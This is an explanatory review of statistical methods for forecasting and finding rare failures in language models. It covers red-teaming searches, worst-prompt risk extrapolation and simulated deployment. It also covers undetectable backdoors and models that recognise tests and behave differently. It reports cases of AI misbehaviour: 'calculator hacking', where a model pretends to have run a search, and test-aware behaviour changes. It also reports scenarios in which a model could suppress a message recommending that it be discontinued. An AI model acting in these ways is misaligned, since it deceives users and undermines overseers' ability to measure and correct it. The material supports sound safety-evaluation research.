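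Normalised probability is also a poor guide to how often a response will appear. One harmful response had a normalised probability of about 0.005, so if it was 50 tokens long, its actual probability was around 10⁻¹¹⁵. Any particular long text is improbable, but a 50-token response with a normalised probability of 0.5 would have an actual probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Estimating the failure rate would require weighting the responses and adding up every kind of failure.

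BLOOM-WILT, a 2026 method, looks for failures in whole conversations. It builds on *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an auditing tool that measures how often and how severely a chosen behaviour occurs in automatically generated scenarios. In BLOOM-WILT, a model playing the user revises its approach after seeing how earlier conversations scored. The method also changes how each token of the target model's replies is sampled. It combines the target's usual probabilities with the probabilities the target gives when instructed to misbehave, and excludes any token whose usual probability is too low.

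In a test of whether Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm, keeping the worst of several ordinary conversations gave an average severity of 51% of the maximum. The search raised this to 100%, and nearly all of the gain came from altering the replies. The typical probability of a token under the unaltered model also rose, from about 28% to 40%.

The failures can still be rare despite that rise. Suppose a harmful reply has 100 tokens, and the model gives 90 of them a probability of 0.6 and the other 10 a probability of 0.05. The average probability per token is 0.545. But if the reply becomes harmful only when the model picks all 10 unlikely tokens, the chance of that is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. The method is better suited to its main purpose of supplying examples that developers can study and use in training.

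### How realistic is the reference?

All of these methods rely on a model or a set of old conversations to decide what is ordinary. Li and colleagues use the target model, but the text it rates as probable may differ from what people type into a chat window. The 1.4 million queries used in abstractive red-teaming came from real conversations and from datasets of human preferences, but they include only the first message of each conversation. The researchers also removed exact duplicates, so a query that a thousand people had sent counted once. A search based on such data could completely miss failures that arise late in a conversation or in a new kind of use, such as the personal advice that OpenAI had not prepared for.

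Optimisation makes errors in the reference more serious, because a search tends to find prompts whose probability the reference overstates. Suppose R gives an odd phrase a probability of 1 in 10,000, but users send it once in ten billion prompts, and it causes a failure half the time. Under R, it contributes 5 in 100,000 to the failure rate. If all other failures contribute 1 in 100,000, an attacker trained with b at 1 would use the phrase in five sixths of its prompts.

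*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* gives a theoretical argument that a KL penalty may not reliably control an advanced AI agent when the reference is a predictive model of trusted behaviour. Investigators are much weaker than such agents, but their training uses the same kind of penalty.

A developer can check whether people would send the prompts a search finds by comparing them with recent prompts from its own users. This is easier for categories than for single prompts, because a classifier can count how many recent prompts fit a description, while an exact wording may never recur. If none of a million randomly chosen prompts fits, the rule of three puts the category's share below 3 in a million with 95% confidence, which could still mean up to 3,000 prompts a day for a model that receives a billion. Outside testers seldom have these records and have to rely on public logs.

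The objection matters much less when the aim is only to show that a failure exists. A reader can see that somebody might ask the question about grout, whatever probability a reference model gives it. Anthropic similarly presents failures in its own experiments with AI agents as early warning signs, not real-world incidents. It is harder to decide which failures to fix first without knowing how often each occurs. *WeirdChat* ranks its patterns by a language model's ratings of how surprising or dangerous they are, so a developer would still need records of real use to tell which ones its users are likely to encounter.

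## Can a small test predict failures at the scale of deployment?

Even a perfectly realistic set of test prompts is small compared with the number of prompts a model receives after release. If a developer tests 1,000 prompts and users then send a billion, the riskiest prompts will almost certainly be ones the developer didn't test. Jones and colleagues forecast how risky those prompts will be from the elicitation probabilities of the test prompts, which carry more information than a count of failures. The increase in the highest probabilities as the test grows can help predict how high they would be in a much larger set.

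### Extending a line

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest counts as a one-in-1,000 score and the tenth highest as a one-in-100 score.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten scores against the logarithm of their rarity.
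5. Extend the line to the number of prompts in the deployment, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The score rises with p, from about −2.6 when p is one in a million to 0.4 when p is a half. If the scores lie on a straight line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and is forecast to fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

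| Number of prompts | −log p of the worst prompt | Worst-prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 (forecast) |

The second logarithm keeps the forecast below 1. Extending log p itself in a straight line would give 0.01 for 10,000 prompts, 1 for 100,000 and an impossible 100 for a million.

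Small changes in the test results can change the forecast substantially. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had p = 0.0003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 0.06, and with p = 0.00003 it would be about 0.003. Using ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, and the method as published doesn't include error bars.

A developer can also use the line to estimate how common very risky prompts are. In the example, the line reaches a probability of one half at about 2.4 billion prompts. Every two or three days, a service that receives a billion prompts a day would therefore get one that fails more than half the time. But this estimate extends the line to more than two million times the size of the test.

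### Why the line might be straight

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest and lowest values in large samples. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central theorem concerns the highest of n independent draws. If the distribution of that highest value, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as n grows, the shape belongs to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull.

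Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, this share falls exponentially, so that

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is the one at which S(ψ) = 1/n, which gives

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

This is a straight line in log n. The researchers expect the Gumbel family because of an analogy with training. A language model's average error on new text tends to fall as a power of the computing used to train it. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p might fall as a power of n. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but it still has to be tested against data.

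The theorem alone doesn't guarantee a straight line. If the scores followed a bell curve, their maximum would also approach the Gumbel shape, but log S would keep bending downwards. A line fitted to a small test would then eventually give forecasts that were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the line has to stay nearly straight up to the size of the deployment.

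The test also has to include the kinds of prompts that will be riskiest in use. In the earlier example, ten of the million prompts each fail 90% of the time. About 99% of random tests of 1,000 prompts would include none of the ten, and the other prompts' scores would not reveal them. Schwarzer and Niekum built a similar case using a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the set, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. As a result, the forecasts tended to be too low.

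In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The prediction would fail if the lake had a cold layer just below the deepest measurement, and a rare kind of prompt makes the method's forecast fail in the same way.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose ten chemical and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 requests for information about each substance. The researchers removed any request that already contained the key word of the answer. They then measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each, which had not been trained as an assistant. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-prompt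 risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

In most of these tests, the researchers chose one sentence containing harmful information for each substance and calculated the probability that the model would give exactly that sentence. This takes a single run of the model per prompt, while estimating the probability of any harmful response takes many sampled responses. The calculation leaves out other wordings of the same information, so its result can be far lower than the true elicitation probability.

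The researchers compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and calculates the highest value to expect from it, so it extrapolates from typical prompts instead of the riskiest ones. The paper gives the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into the factor by which forecasts were typically off.

| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
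|---|---|---|
| Typical error, tests of 100 prompts | about 105-fold | about 255-fold |
| Typical error, tests of 1,000 prompts | about 22-fold | about 210-fold |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line benefited much more from a larger test. The ten highest scores are the top tenth of 100 prompts but the top hundredth of 1,000, so the larger test reaches further into the tail that the method extrapolates.

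The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-prompt risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000. The average error across all the forecasts was about 50-fold, so the 28% outside the factor of ten must have been off by more than 1,000-fold on average. Many of these misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average difference between the forecast and the true risk was less than 0.02. Forecasting 10⁻⁹ when the true risk is 10⁻⁵ is a 10,000-fold error, but at either probability a failure would be unlikely in a few thousand uses.

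Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated about half as often as the baseline. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of its tendency to overestimate to how it assigns rarity to the highest scores. The top score in a test of 1,000 counts as a one-in-1,000 score, but by luck it is sometimes much rarer, and its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is closer to one in 1,800. The line therefore rises too steeply on average. A developer can't rely on this as a safety margin, because a bend in the tail or a missing kind of prompt can cause a larger error in the other direction.

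The method did better at forecasting how many prompts would exceed a given risk level when very few or no test prompts did. Its typical error was about sixfold, compared with more than 4,000-fold for the baseline. These forecasts used another stand-in, the probability that the model would produce one key word once it had begun the harmful sentence.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test without these stand-ins. They sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests. They counted a response as harmful if it contained the key word anywhere, so a refusal that mentioned the word would also have counted. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When the worst prompt in the test drew harmful responses less than half the time but the worst in the deployment drew them more than half the time, the forecast correctly exceeded one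 half in 75% of cases. These results are more encouraging than the main one, but the probabilities of a harmful response were much higher and the deployments smaller.

In a separate experiment on ordinary use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that set up an assistant for work such as sales or medicine. Under each one, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, it chose between creating new policies for a government agency, which counted as power-seeking, and analysing the agency's existing ones. On single questions, the forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. On sets of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choices in such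 questions may not match its behaviour when it can answer freely.

### Forecasting risk for new wordings

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with direct estimates of the probability of any harmful response, using the importance sampling method described earlier. They had such estimates for the 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests that Grok-3 had written. They put a random 30% of these in a test set and treated the rest as the deployment. From the test set, they predicted the chance that at least one of n new prompts would have an elicitation probability above a threshold t:

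chance = 1 − F(t)ⁿ

Here F(t) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of t or less. For example, if 1% of test prompts have a probability above 0.1, the chance that 100 new prompts include at least one above 0.1 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The predictions closely matched the results for the held-out prompts at a range of thresholds.

This result supports using direct estimates, but the task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The random split put rewordings of the same request on both sides. The chance that none of a request's 25 rewordings fell in the test set is about 1 in 7,500, so the experiment tested new wordings of known requests, not new requests.

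The formula also can't predict a prompt riskier than any in the test. If no test prompt exceeds the threshold, F(t) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero, however many prompts users send. Predicting riskier prompts requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the straight-line method. The ten highest estimates would first need checking with fresh responses.

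### Forecasts on prompts from real users

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the straight-line forecast on 85,601 real prompts from the WildChat logs that the dataset's moderation records marked as toxic. They measured how likely each of 11 open-weight models was to begin its response with an offensive word. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the size where the forecast was furthest below the true worst-prompt risk, that risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast in the median trial, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

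These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the test and hardly counted as a tail. The range of 5 to 246 also comes from choosing each model's worst result. In a related analysis of Qwen3-0.6B, the deployment was always ten times as large as the test. The average forecast was too low with tests of 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. The researchers suspect that the scores flatten out near an upper limit while the line keeps rising, but their checks were inconclusive. A larger test therefore doesn't always make the forecast more accurate, and the direction of the error in one test is a poor guide to its direction in the next.

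Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model further to make the forecast accurate. The training reduces the gap between the forecast and the highest scores in a larger set, with penalties that discourage changes to the model's ordinary behaviour. In the password game, this cut the squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, their first attempt turned most of the models' replies into strings of asterisks. A gentler version left ordinary replies almost unaffected and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The researchers warn that this training might lower a model's risk score without making it safer, for example by shifting misbehaviour to later in the response.

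OpenAI has tested a different kind of forecast against the traffic after a release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*) take users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A judge counts the bad responses. This is plain Monte Carlo sampling with the earlier model's prompts used in place of D, and it estimates the overall rate of bad responses, not the worst-prompt risk.

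The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour after the release but before looking at the results. The table gives six of them as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
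| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. The simulation was more useful when behaviour had changed. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the GPT-5.2 rate was.

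To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment. Most of the large errors remained, so the main cause was the difference between the simulation and the live product, for example in how tools worked. Changes in what users asked would alone have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold.

The method can't replace a forecast of rare failures, because a simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest adding a form of importance sampling for such cases. No published test has compared a straight-line forecast of worst-prompt risk with the traffic a model received after release.

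### When attackers adapt

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues both assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. People trying to break a model have a strong reason to violate this assumption. In the first example, the forecast of 0.017 for 100,000 prompts applies to someone who keeps drawing requests from the same source. An attacker who improves each request after reading the last reply, or runs a gradient search, may find a prompt with a probability of 0.9 after far fewer attempts.

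A change in the prompts can make the forecast fail even if it is too small to show up in ordinary comparisons. Suppose a new attack makes up two in every million prompts. The old and new distributions are almost identical by most measures, but a deployment of a million prompts will contain about two of the attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for a large enough deployment, two distributions can be arbitrarily close on two standard measures and still have very different worst prompts. In their password game, the squared error rose from about 3 to 14 when the test contained only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment contained the others.

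As with the overall rate, a developer can allow for some change in the prompts by assuming a limit on it. If prompts above any given high risk level become at most c times as common, the worst-prompt risk should be no higher than in a deployment c times as large with the old prompts. With c at 1,000, a developer expecting 100,000 prompts would use the example's forecast for 100 million, which is about 0.30 instead of 0.017. Extrapolating further adds error, and nobody knows what value of c would cover a determined attacker.

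Jones and colleagues hope that past usage can supply realistic test prompts. The results from ChatGPT support this, at least for common behaviours among ordinary users and between successive releases, but much less for rare attacks. An attack that accounts for one prompt in ten million barely affects an average rate, and past usage can't contain an attack invented after the release.

Jones and colleagues also suggest that developers keep forecasting after release. Developers would track the highest elicitation probability among recent prompts to see how close the model is to a failure, and use the line to estimate how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. Updating the forecast with new prompts would also make it depend less on the original test.

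Monitoring of this kind should work best when risk rises gradually, as it might if users slowly took up a new kind of request. It would give little warning of a prompt that already works 90% of the time when someone first posts it online. Estimating elicitation probabilities for every prompt would be very expensive, so a developer would probably check a sample. If the developer checks 10,000 random prompts a day and the attack accounts for one prompt in a million, the sample will include it about once in 100 days. On a service with a billion prompts a day, attackers would by then have used it about 100,000 times. Checking suspicious prompts more often would shorten the delay, but only if the filter that selects them flags the new attack.

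## How much of a model's behaviour can such tests cover?

How much of a model's behaviour remains unseen after testing or monitoring depends on what the developer counts.

| Coverage of | Question | Can a tester measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What share of all possible prompts has the tester tried? | Yes, but it is always close to zero |
| Responses | How likely is one prompt to get a kind of response the tester has already seen? | Yes, by sampling the prompt repeatedly |
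| Kinds of behaviour | What share of the model's kinds of behaviour has the tester seen? | Only against a fixed list, or by a rough estimate |
| Probability mass | What share of all responses in use belong to kinds the tester has already seen? | Yes, from a random sample of use |

The share of possible prompts that a set of tests covers is easy to calculate but of little use. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ (50,000¹⁰) ten-token prompts, so a billion tests would cover about one in 10³⁸ of them. Most of those prompts are nonsense that nobody will send, so a set of tests can be good without including them.

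Low coverage of responses matters because a few responses to a prompt can easily miss its failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) defines hidden failures as those that appear only in a longer run of repeated sampling. It proposes using a short first round to learn which properties of prompts are associated with failure, then sampling prompts with those properties more often.

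Testers often report coverage as the number of kinds of behaviour they have triggered from a list they wrote themselves. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, counts how many of six threat categories a search has triggered. A search that triggers all six has complete coverage by this measure, even if the model has a seventh kind of failure that is not on the list.

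### Estimating what a sample has missed

Tests can cover most of the probability mass of a model's responses without finding every kind of response. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from actual use, takes one response to each, and sorts the responses into kinds. If 40 kinds appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the chance that the next response is of a new kind, is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

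The estimate follows from a short calculation. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the chance that it appears exactly once in n independent draws is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives

E[number of kinds seen once] / n = Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term on the right is the chance that kind i is absent from n − 1 draws, multiplied by the chance that it appears in the next draw. The sum is therefore the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, which is almost the same as after n. *Forking* (2026) uses this identity to study how often language data contains new word sequences. The tester doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

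In the example, the number of kinds seen once would typically vary by about six between samples, so the estimate would usually fall between about 0.3% and 0.5%. Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution are much weaker. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n, which corresponds to an error of about 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 responses. A bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within about 5.1 points of the truth.

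Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the same formula for deciding when to release software. They divide the number of defects that testers reported exactly once by the number of reports, and treat the result as an upper bound on the chance that a user meets an unknown defect, though it is an upper bound only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of samples. A developer who needs a reliable upper bound has to add a margin.

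The missing mass is only an upper limit on the combined rate of all unseen failures, because most new kinds of response will be harmless. If a failure on the tester's list appears in none of the 10,000 responses, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.03% on its rate. The missing mass is more useful for failures that nobody listed, as long as whoever sorts the responses would notice something new.

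Williams and colleagues separate the problem of sampling enough conversations from the problem of detecting misbehaviour in them. They found that an automated audit of their simulated ChatGPT conversations would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in 0.003% or more of real conversations with GPT-5.4, and an audit after release found none. But calculator hacking was the only new behaviour available for testing the audit, and it was fairly common, so how well the audit would detect rarer or subtler behaviours is unknown.

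A sample can cover nearly all of the probability mass and still miss many kinds of behaviour. Böhme (2018) showed this in *STADS* with fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He treated each path through a program's code as a species and applied the methods ecologists use to estimate undiscovered species. In 12 hours, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs through an image-processing program and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The missing mass, or the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path, was therefore about 7 in a million.

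To estimate the number of missing paths, Böhme used a formula from ecology:

unseen kinds ≈ (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)

The fuzzer had seen 70 paths exactly twice, which gives an estimate of 447²/140, or about 1,430 unseen paths. By this estimate, it had found only 78% of the paths, although the rest made up less than a thousandth of a percent of its inputs. The estimate turned out to be much too high. In the next six and a half days, the fuzzer found only 448 more paths, and the estimate of those still unseen fell to 16.

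### How the grouping changes the estimate

All these estimates depend on the rule for deciding whether two responses are of the same kind. If the tester sorts 10,000 responses only into refusals and answers, no kind appears just once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. If any difference in wording makes a new kind, nearly every long response is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. A useful rule lies between these extremes, and people can disagree about where. Böhme cites a study in which expert taxonomists were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

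Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models, mostly to measure knowledge or detect wrong answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) groups repeated responses to one prompt by meaning. If ten responses contain four meanings, two of which appear only once, the estimated coverage is 80% and the estimated number of meanings is 4/0.8, or five. If all ten have different meanings, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula fails because it divides by zero. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) therefore combines coverage with a measure of how closely the responses' meanings are related, and reports the largest gains with very few responses.

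In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many theorems and diseases nine models could name. They asked each model 3,000 times to name 50 diseases, matched the answers to a medical database, and used a smoothed version of the Good–Turing estimator to predict how many more diseases would appear in 100 times as many answers. Depending on the model and the grouping, the names already seen made up 19% to 100% of the estimated total.

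Some of the estimates contradict one another. The researchers estimated that Mistral-7B could name 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds, although the second group includes the first. Extrapolating 100-fold is much harder than estimating the chance that the next answer will be new. Estimates of how many kinds of failure a model has warrant at least as much caution from safety testers, because there is no database for deciding which failures are the same.

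### When an adaptive search chose the samples

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that all samples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. That distribution can be biased, but the estimate applies only to it. If a generator writes mostly chemistry questions, the estimate is valid for that generator's questions but not for the questions users ask. An adaptive search changes its distribution as it learns, so the estimate can then be too high or too low.

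An attacker that finds one trick and repeats it, like the one that kept using the word "invisible", might produce the same few kinds of failure in ten thousand attempts. Almost no kind would appear just once, so the estimated missing mass would be close to zero even though the attacker had tried little else. If the attacker instead rejected everything similar to its earlier finds, every kind would appear once and the estimate would be 100%, however few kinds remained to be found. For this reason, Böhme excludes tools that design every input to follow a new path.

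Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and make small changes to it. In Böhme's example, the number of paths found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 after nearly six hours. Then the fuzzer reached a new part of the program and the total eventually rose to 5,392, a jump the estimates did not predict.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the remaining risk for greybox fuzzers. The probability of finding a particular error rises during the search, because each discovery can bring the fuzzer closer to it. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. The paper introduces new estimators to correct for this bias. Automated red-teaming also builds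 on its earlier successes, so the usual estimators likely underestimate its remaining risk too.

A tester can estimate how much of a model's behaviour a search missed by comparing its findings with a separate random sample. Suppose a search has found 200 kinds of behaviour, and 30 of 10,000 random responses show kinds that are not among them. The search then missed about 0.3% of the probability mass. This estimate is valid however the search worked, because the search did not influence the random sample.

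The usual estimate can also be too high when one test shows many new kinds at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) illustrate this with a program whose hundredth run enters a rare branch and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. Dividing the number of pieces seen only once by the number of runs gives 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead divide the number of runs that contain at least one such piece by the total number of runs, which gives 3/100. On eight real programs, this method's typical error was a fifth of the usual estimate's.

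The same correction applies to conversations. If 30 of the 40 kinds seen once came from a single conversation and the other 10 each came from a different conversation, the estimate would be 11/10,000 instead of 40/10,000.

### Hidden triggers

A model can have a low missing mass and still contain a trigger that someone has hidden in it. Suppose a model behaves well unless the prompt is one exact string of ten tokens, out of about 10⁴⁷ possible strings. A tester who tried a trillion random strings would have about a 1 in 10³⁵ chance of finding it. Sampling users' prompts would not help if only the person who planted the trigger knows it. An estimate of practically zero missing mass would be correct until that person used the trigger.

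A search can do much better than guessing if each correct token in the right position measurably raises the probability of the bad response. A tester could then find a ten-token trigger one position at a time, in at most 10 × 50,000, or 500,000, tries. If the probability doesn't change until all ten tokens are right, the search is no better than guessing.

A backdoor is a hidden change that lets someone control a model's output with secretly altered inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any machine-learning model so that no efficient test can detect it by sending inputs and reading outputs. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which requires a secret key, and the proof assumes that nobody can feasibly forge such signatures. A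 test is not efficient if it needs an impractical amount of computing, as trying every input would.

Even a tester with full access to a model may be unable to find a backdoor by inspecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this, but only for certain models that learn from randomly chosen features of their inputs, and only if a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the tester in this case sees every parameter and all the training data. The attacker can use the prescribed data and training algorithm, and needs to control only the random numbers used in training.

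*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the second result to neural networks that are obfuscated after training to hide how they work, and shows how to apply the technique to language models. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful cryptographic tool.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved their results for classifiers whose trainer plants a backdoor on purpose. Their first result means that passing a test based on inputs and outputs, however large or clever, can't rule out such a backdoor. A buyer would need some other assurance, such as control over the model's training. The paper does not show that any released model has a backdoor, or that ordinary training could create one by accident.

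### When a model recognises the test

A model that has learned what tests look like can also behave differently when tested, even without a planted trigger. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to base most of its judgements on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

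There is some evidence that models act on recognising a test, though the ability to recognise one doesn't prove that they do. In tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In these tests, a monitor also judged more often than in simulated conversations that this awareness had affected the model's decisions. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites earlier experiments, set in fictional companies, in which manipulating models' awareness of being tested changed their behaviour.

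If a model can detect tests, its measured failure rate could be far below its rate in real use. Suppose it never fails when it classifies a prompt as a test, and otherwise fails once in 1,000 responses. If it classifies 99% of test prompts and 5% of real prompts as tests, it will fail about once per 100,000 responses in testing and 95 times per 100,000 in real use.

| Setting | Share of prompts the model takes for tests | Failure rate |
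|---|---|---|
| Test | 99% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Real use | 5% | 95 in 100,000 |

With more samples, the tester's estimate would converge on 1 in 100,000, which is 95 times too low. A stronger search would look for the prompts with the highest elicitation probability, but if every prompt it tries contains the cue that gives the test away, it would find only failures that occur even when the model recognises the test. It could do better by producing prompts without the cue, but that would change the test setting.

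Kaur makes the same point in terms of information. If a model follows a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, those tests can reveal only that policy, however many are run. For example, if a safe model and an unsafe one both refuse every harmful request they recognise as a test, 10,000 such refusals are equally likely from either, so a tester can't use them to distinguish the two.

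More realistic tests address the problem of test awareness directly. Williams and colleagues simulated conversations that start from real users' messages, and all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use.

### Varying the situation by design

Testers can also choose features of a situation in advance and measure how each one changes the model's behaviour. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute did this in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They built 11 simulated workplace settings in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, it could suppress a message advising a chief executive to discontinue the AI.

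The researchers varied 12 factors within these settings. Six were strategic, such as a conflict with human goals, a threat of replacement or the prospect of human review, and should matter to an AI pursuing its own goals. The others included instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material and the date. The researchers set each factor at random and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

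Even this many samples can't cover every combination. The factors have between two and eight possible values each, which makes about 7.4 million combinations for a single setting. The researchers therefore assumed that each factor adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of misbehaviour:

log odds = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the factors' values, c₁ to c₁₂ are their effects, and b is a baseline for each model and setting. If a factor doubles the odds, it raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 33% rate to 50%. The formula replaces 7.4 million separate rates with a baseline and 41 effects. However, it has no terms for combinations of factors, so if a model misbehaved only when four particular values occurred together, the fitted effects could easily fail to show it, much as random sampling misses a trigger.

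Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the variation that the 12 factors explained, and for 30% to 70% of it in most models. Their share showed no clear trend as models became more capable. The most consistent trend was that more capable models reacted more strongly to a conflict with human goals. Some of this reaction may be harmless. In one setting, the Claude 4.5 models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending a requested email, which counted as unsanctioned behaviour.

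The researchers also had to guard against what they call circular analysis. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they revised them until some appeared. Suppose a tester revises a scenario that includes a threat to the AI until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees the misbehaviour rate fall. The threat may have had no effect, because a scenario chosen for its high rate will tend to show a lower one after almost any change, just as a prompt chosen for its high failure count would.

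To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They kept revisions that raised the average rate of misbehaviour, which should not favour any one factor. This makes the comparisons between factors more trustworthy, but the researchers still revised the settings to produce misbehaviour, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, also detected that they were being tested. Asking the most capable models to reason inside a tag common in published alignment tests slightly changed their behaviour, which suggests that a test's format can influence its result.

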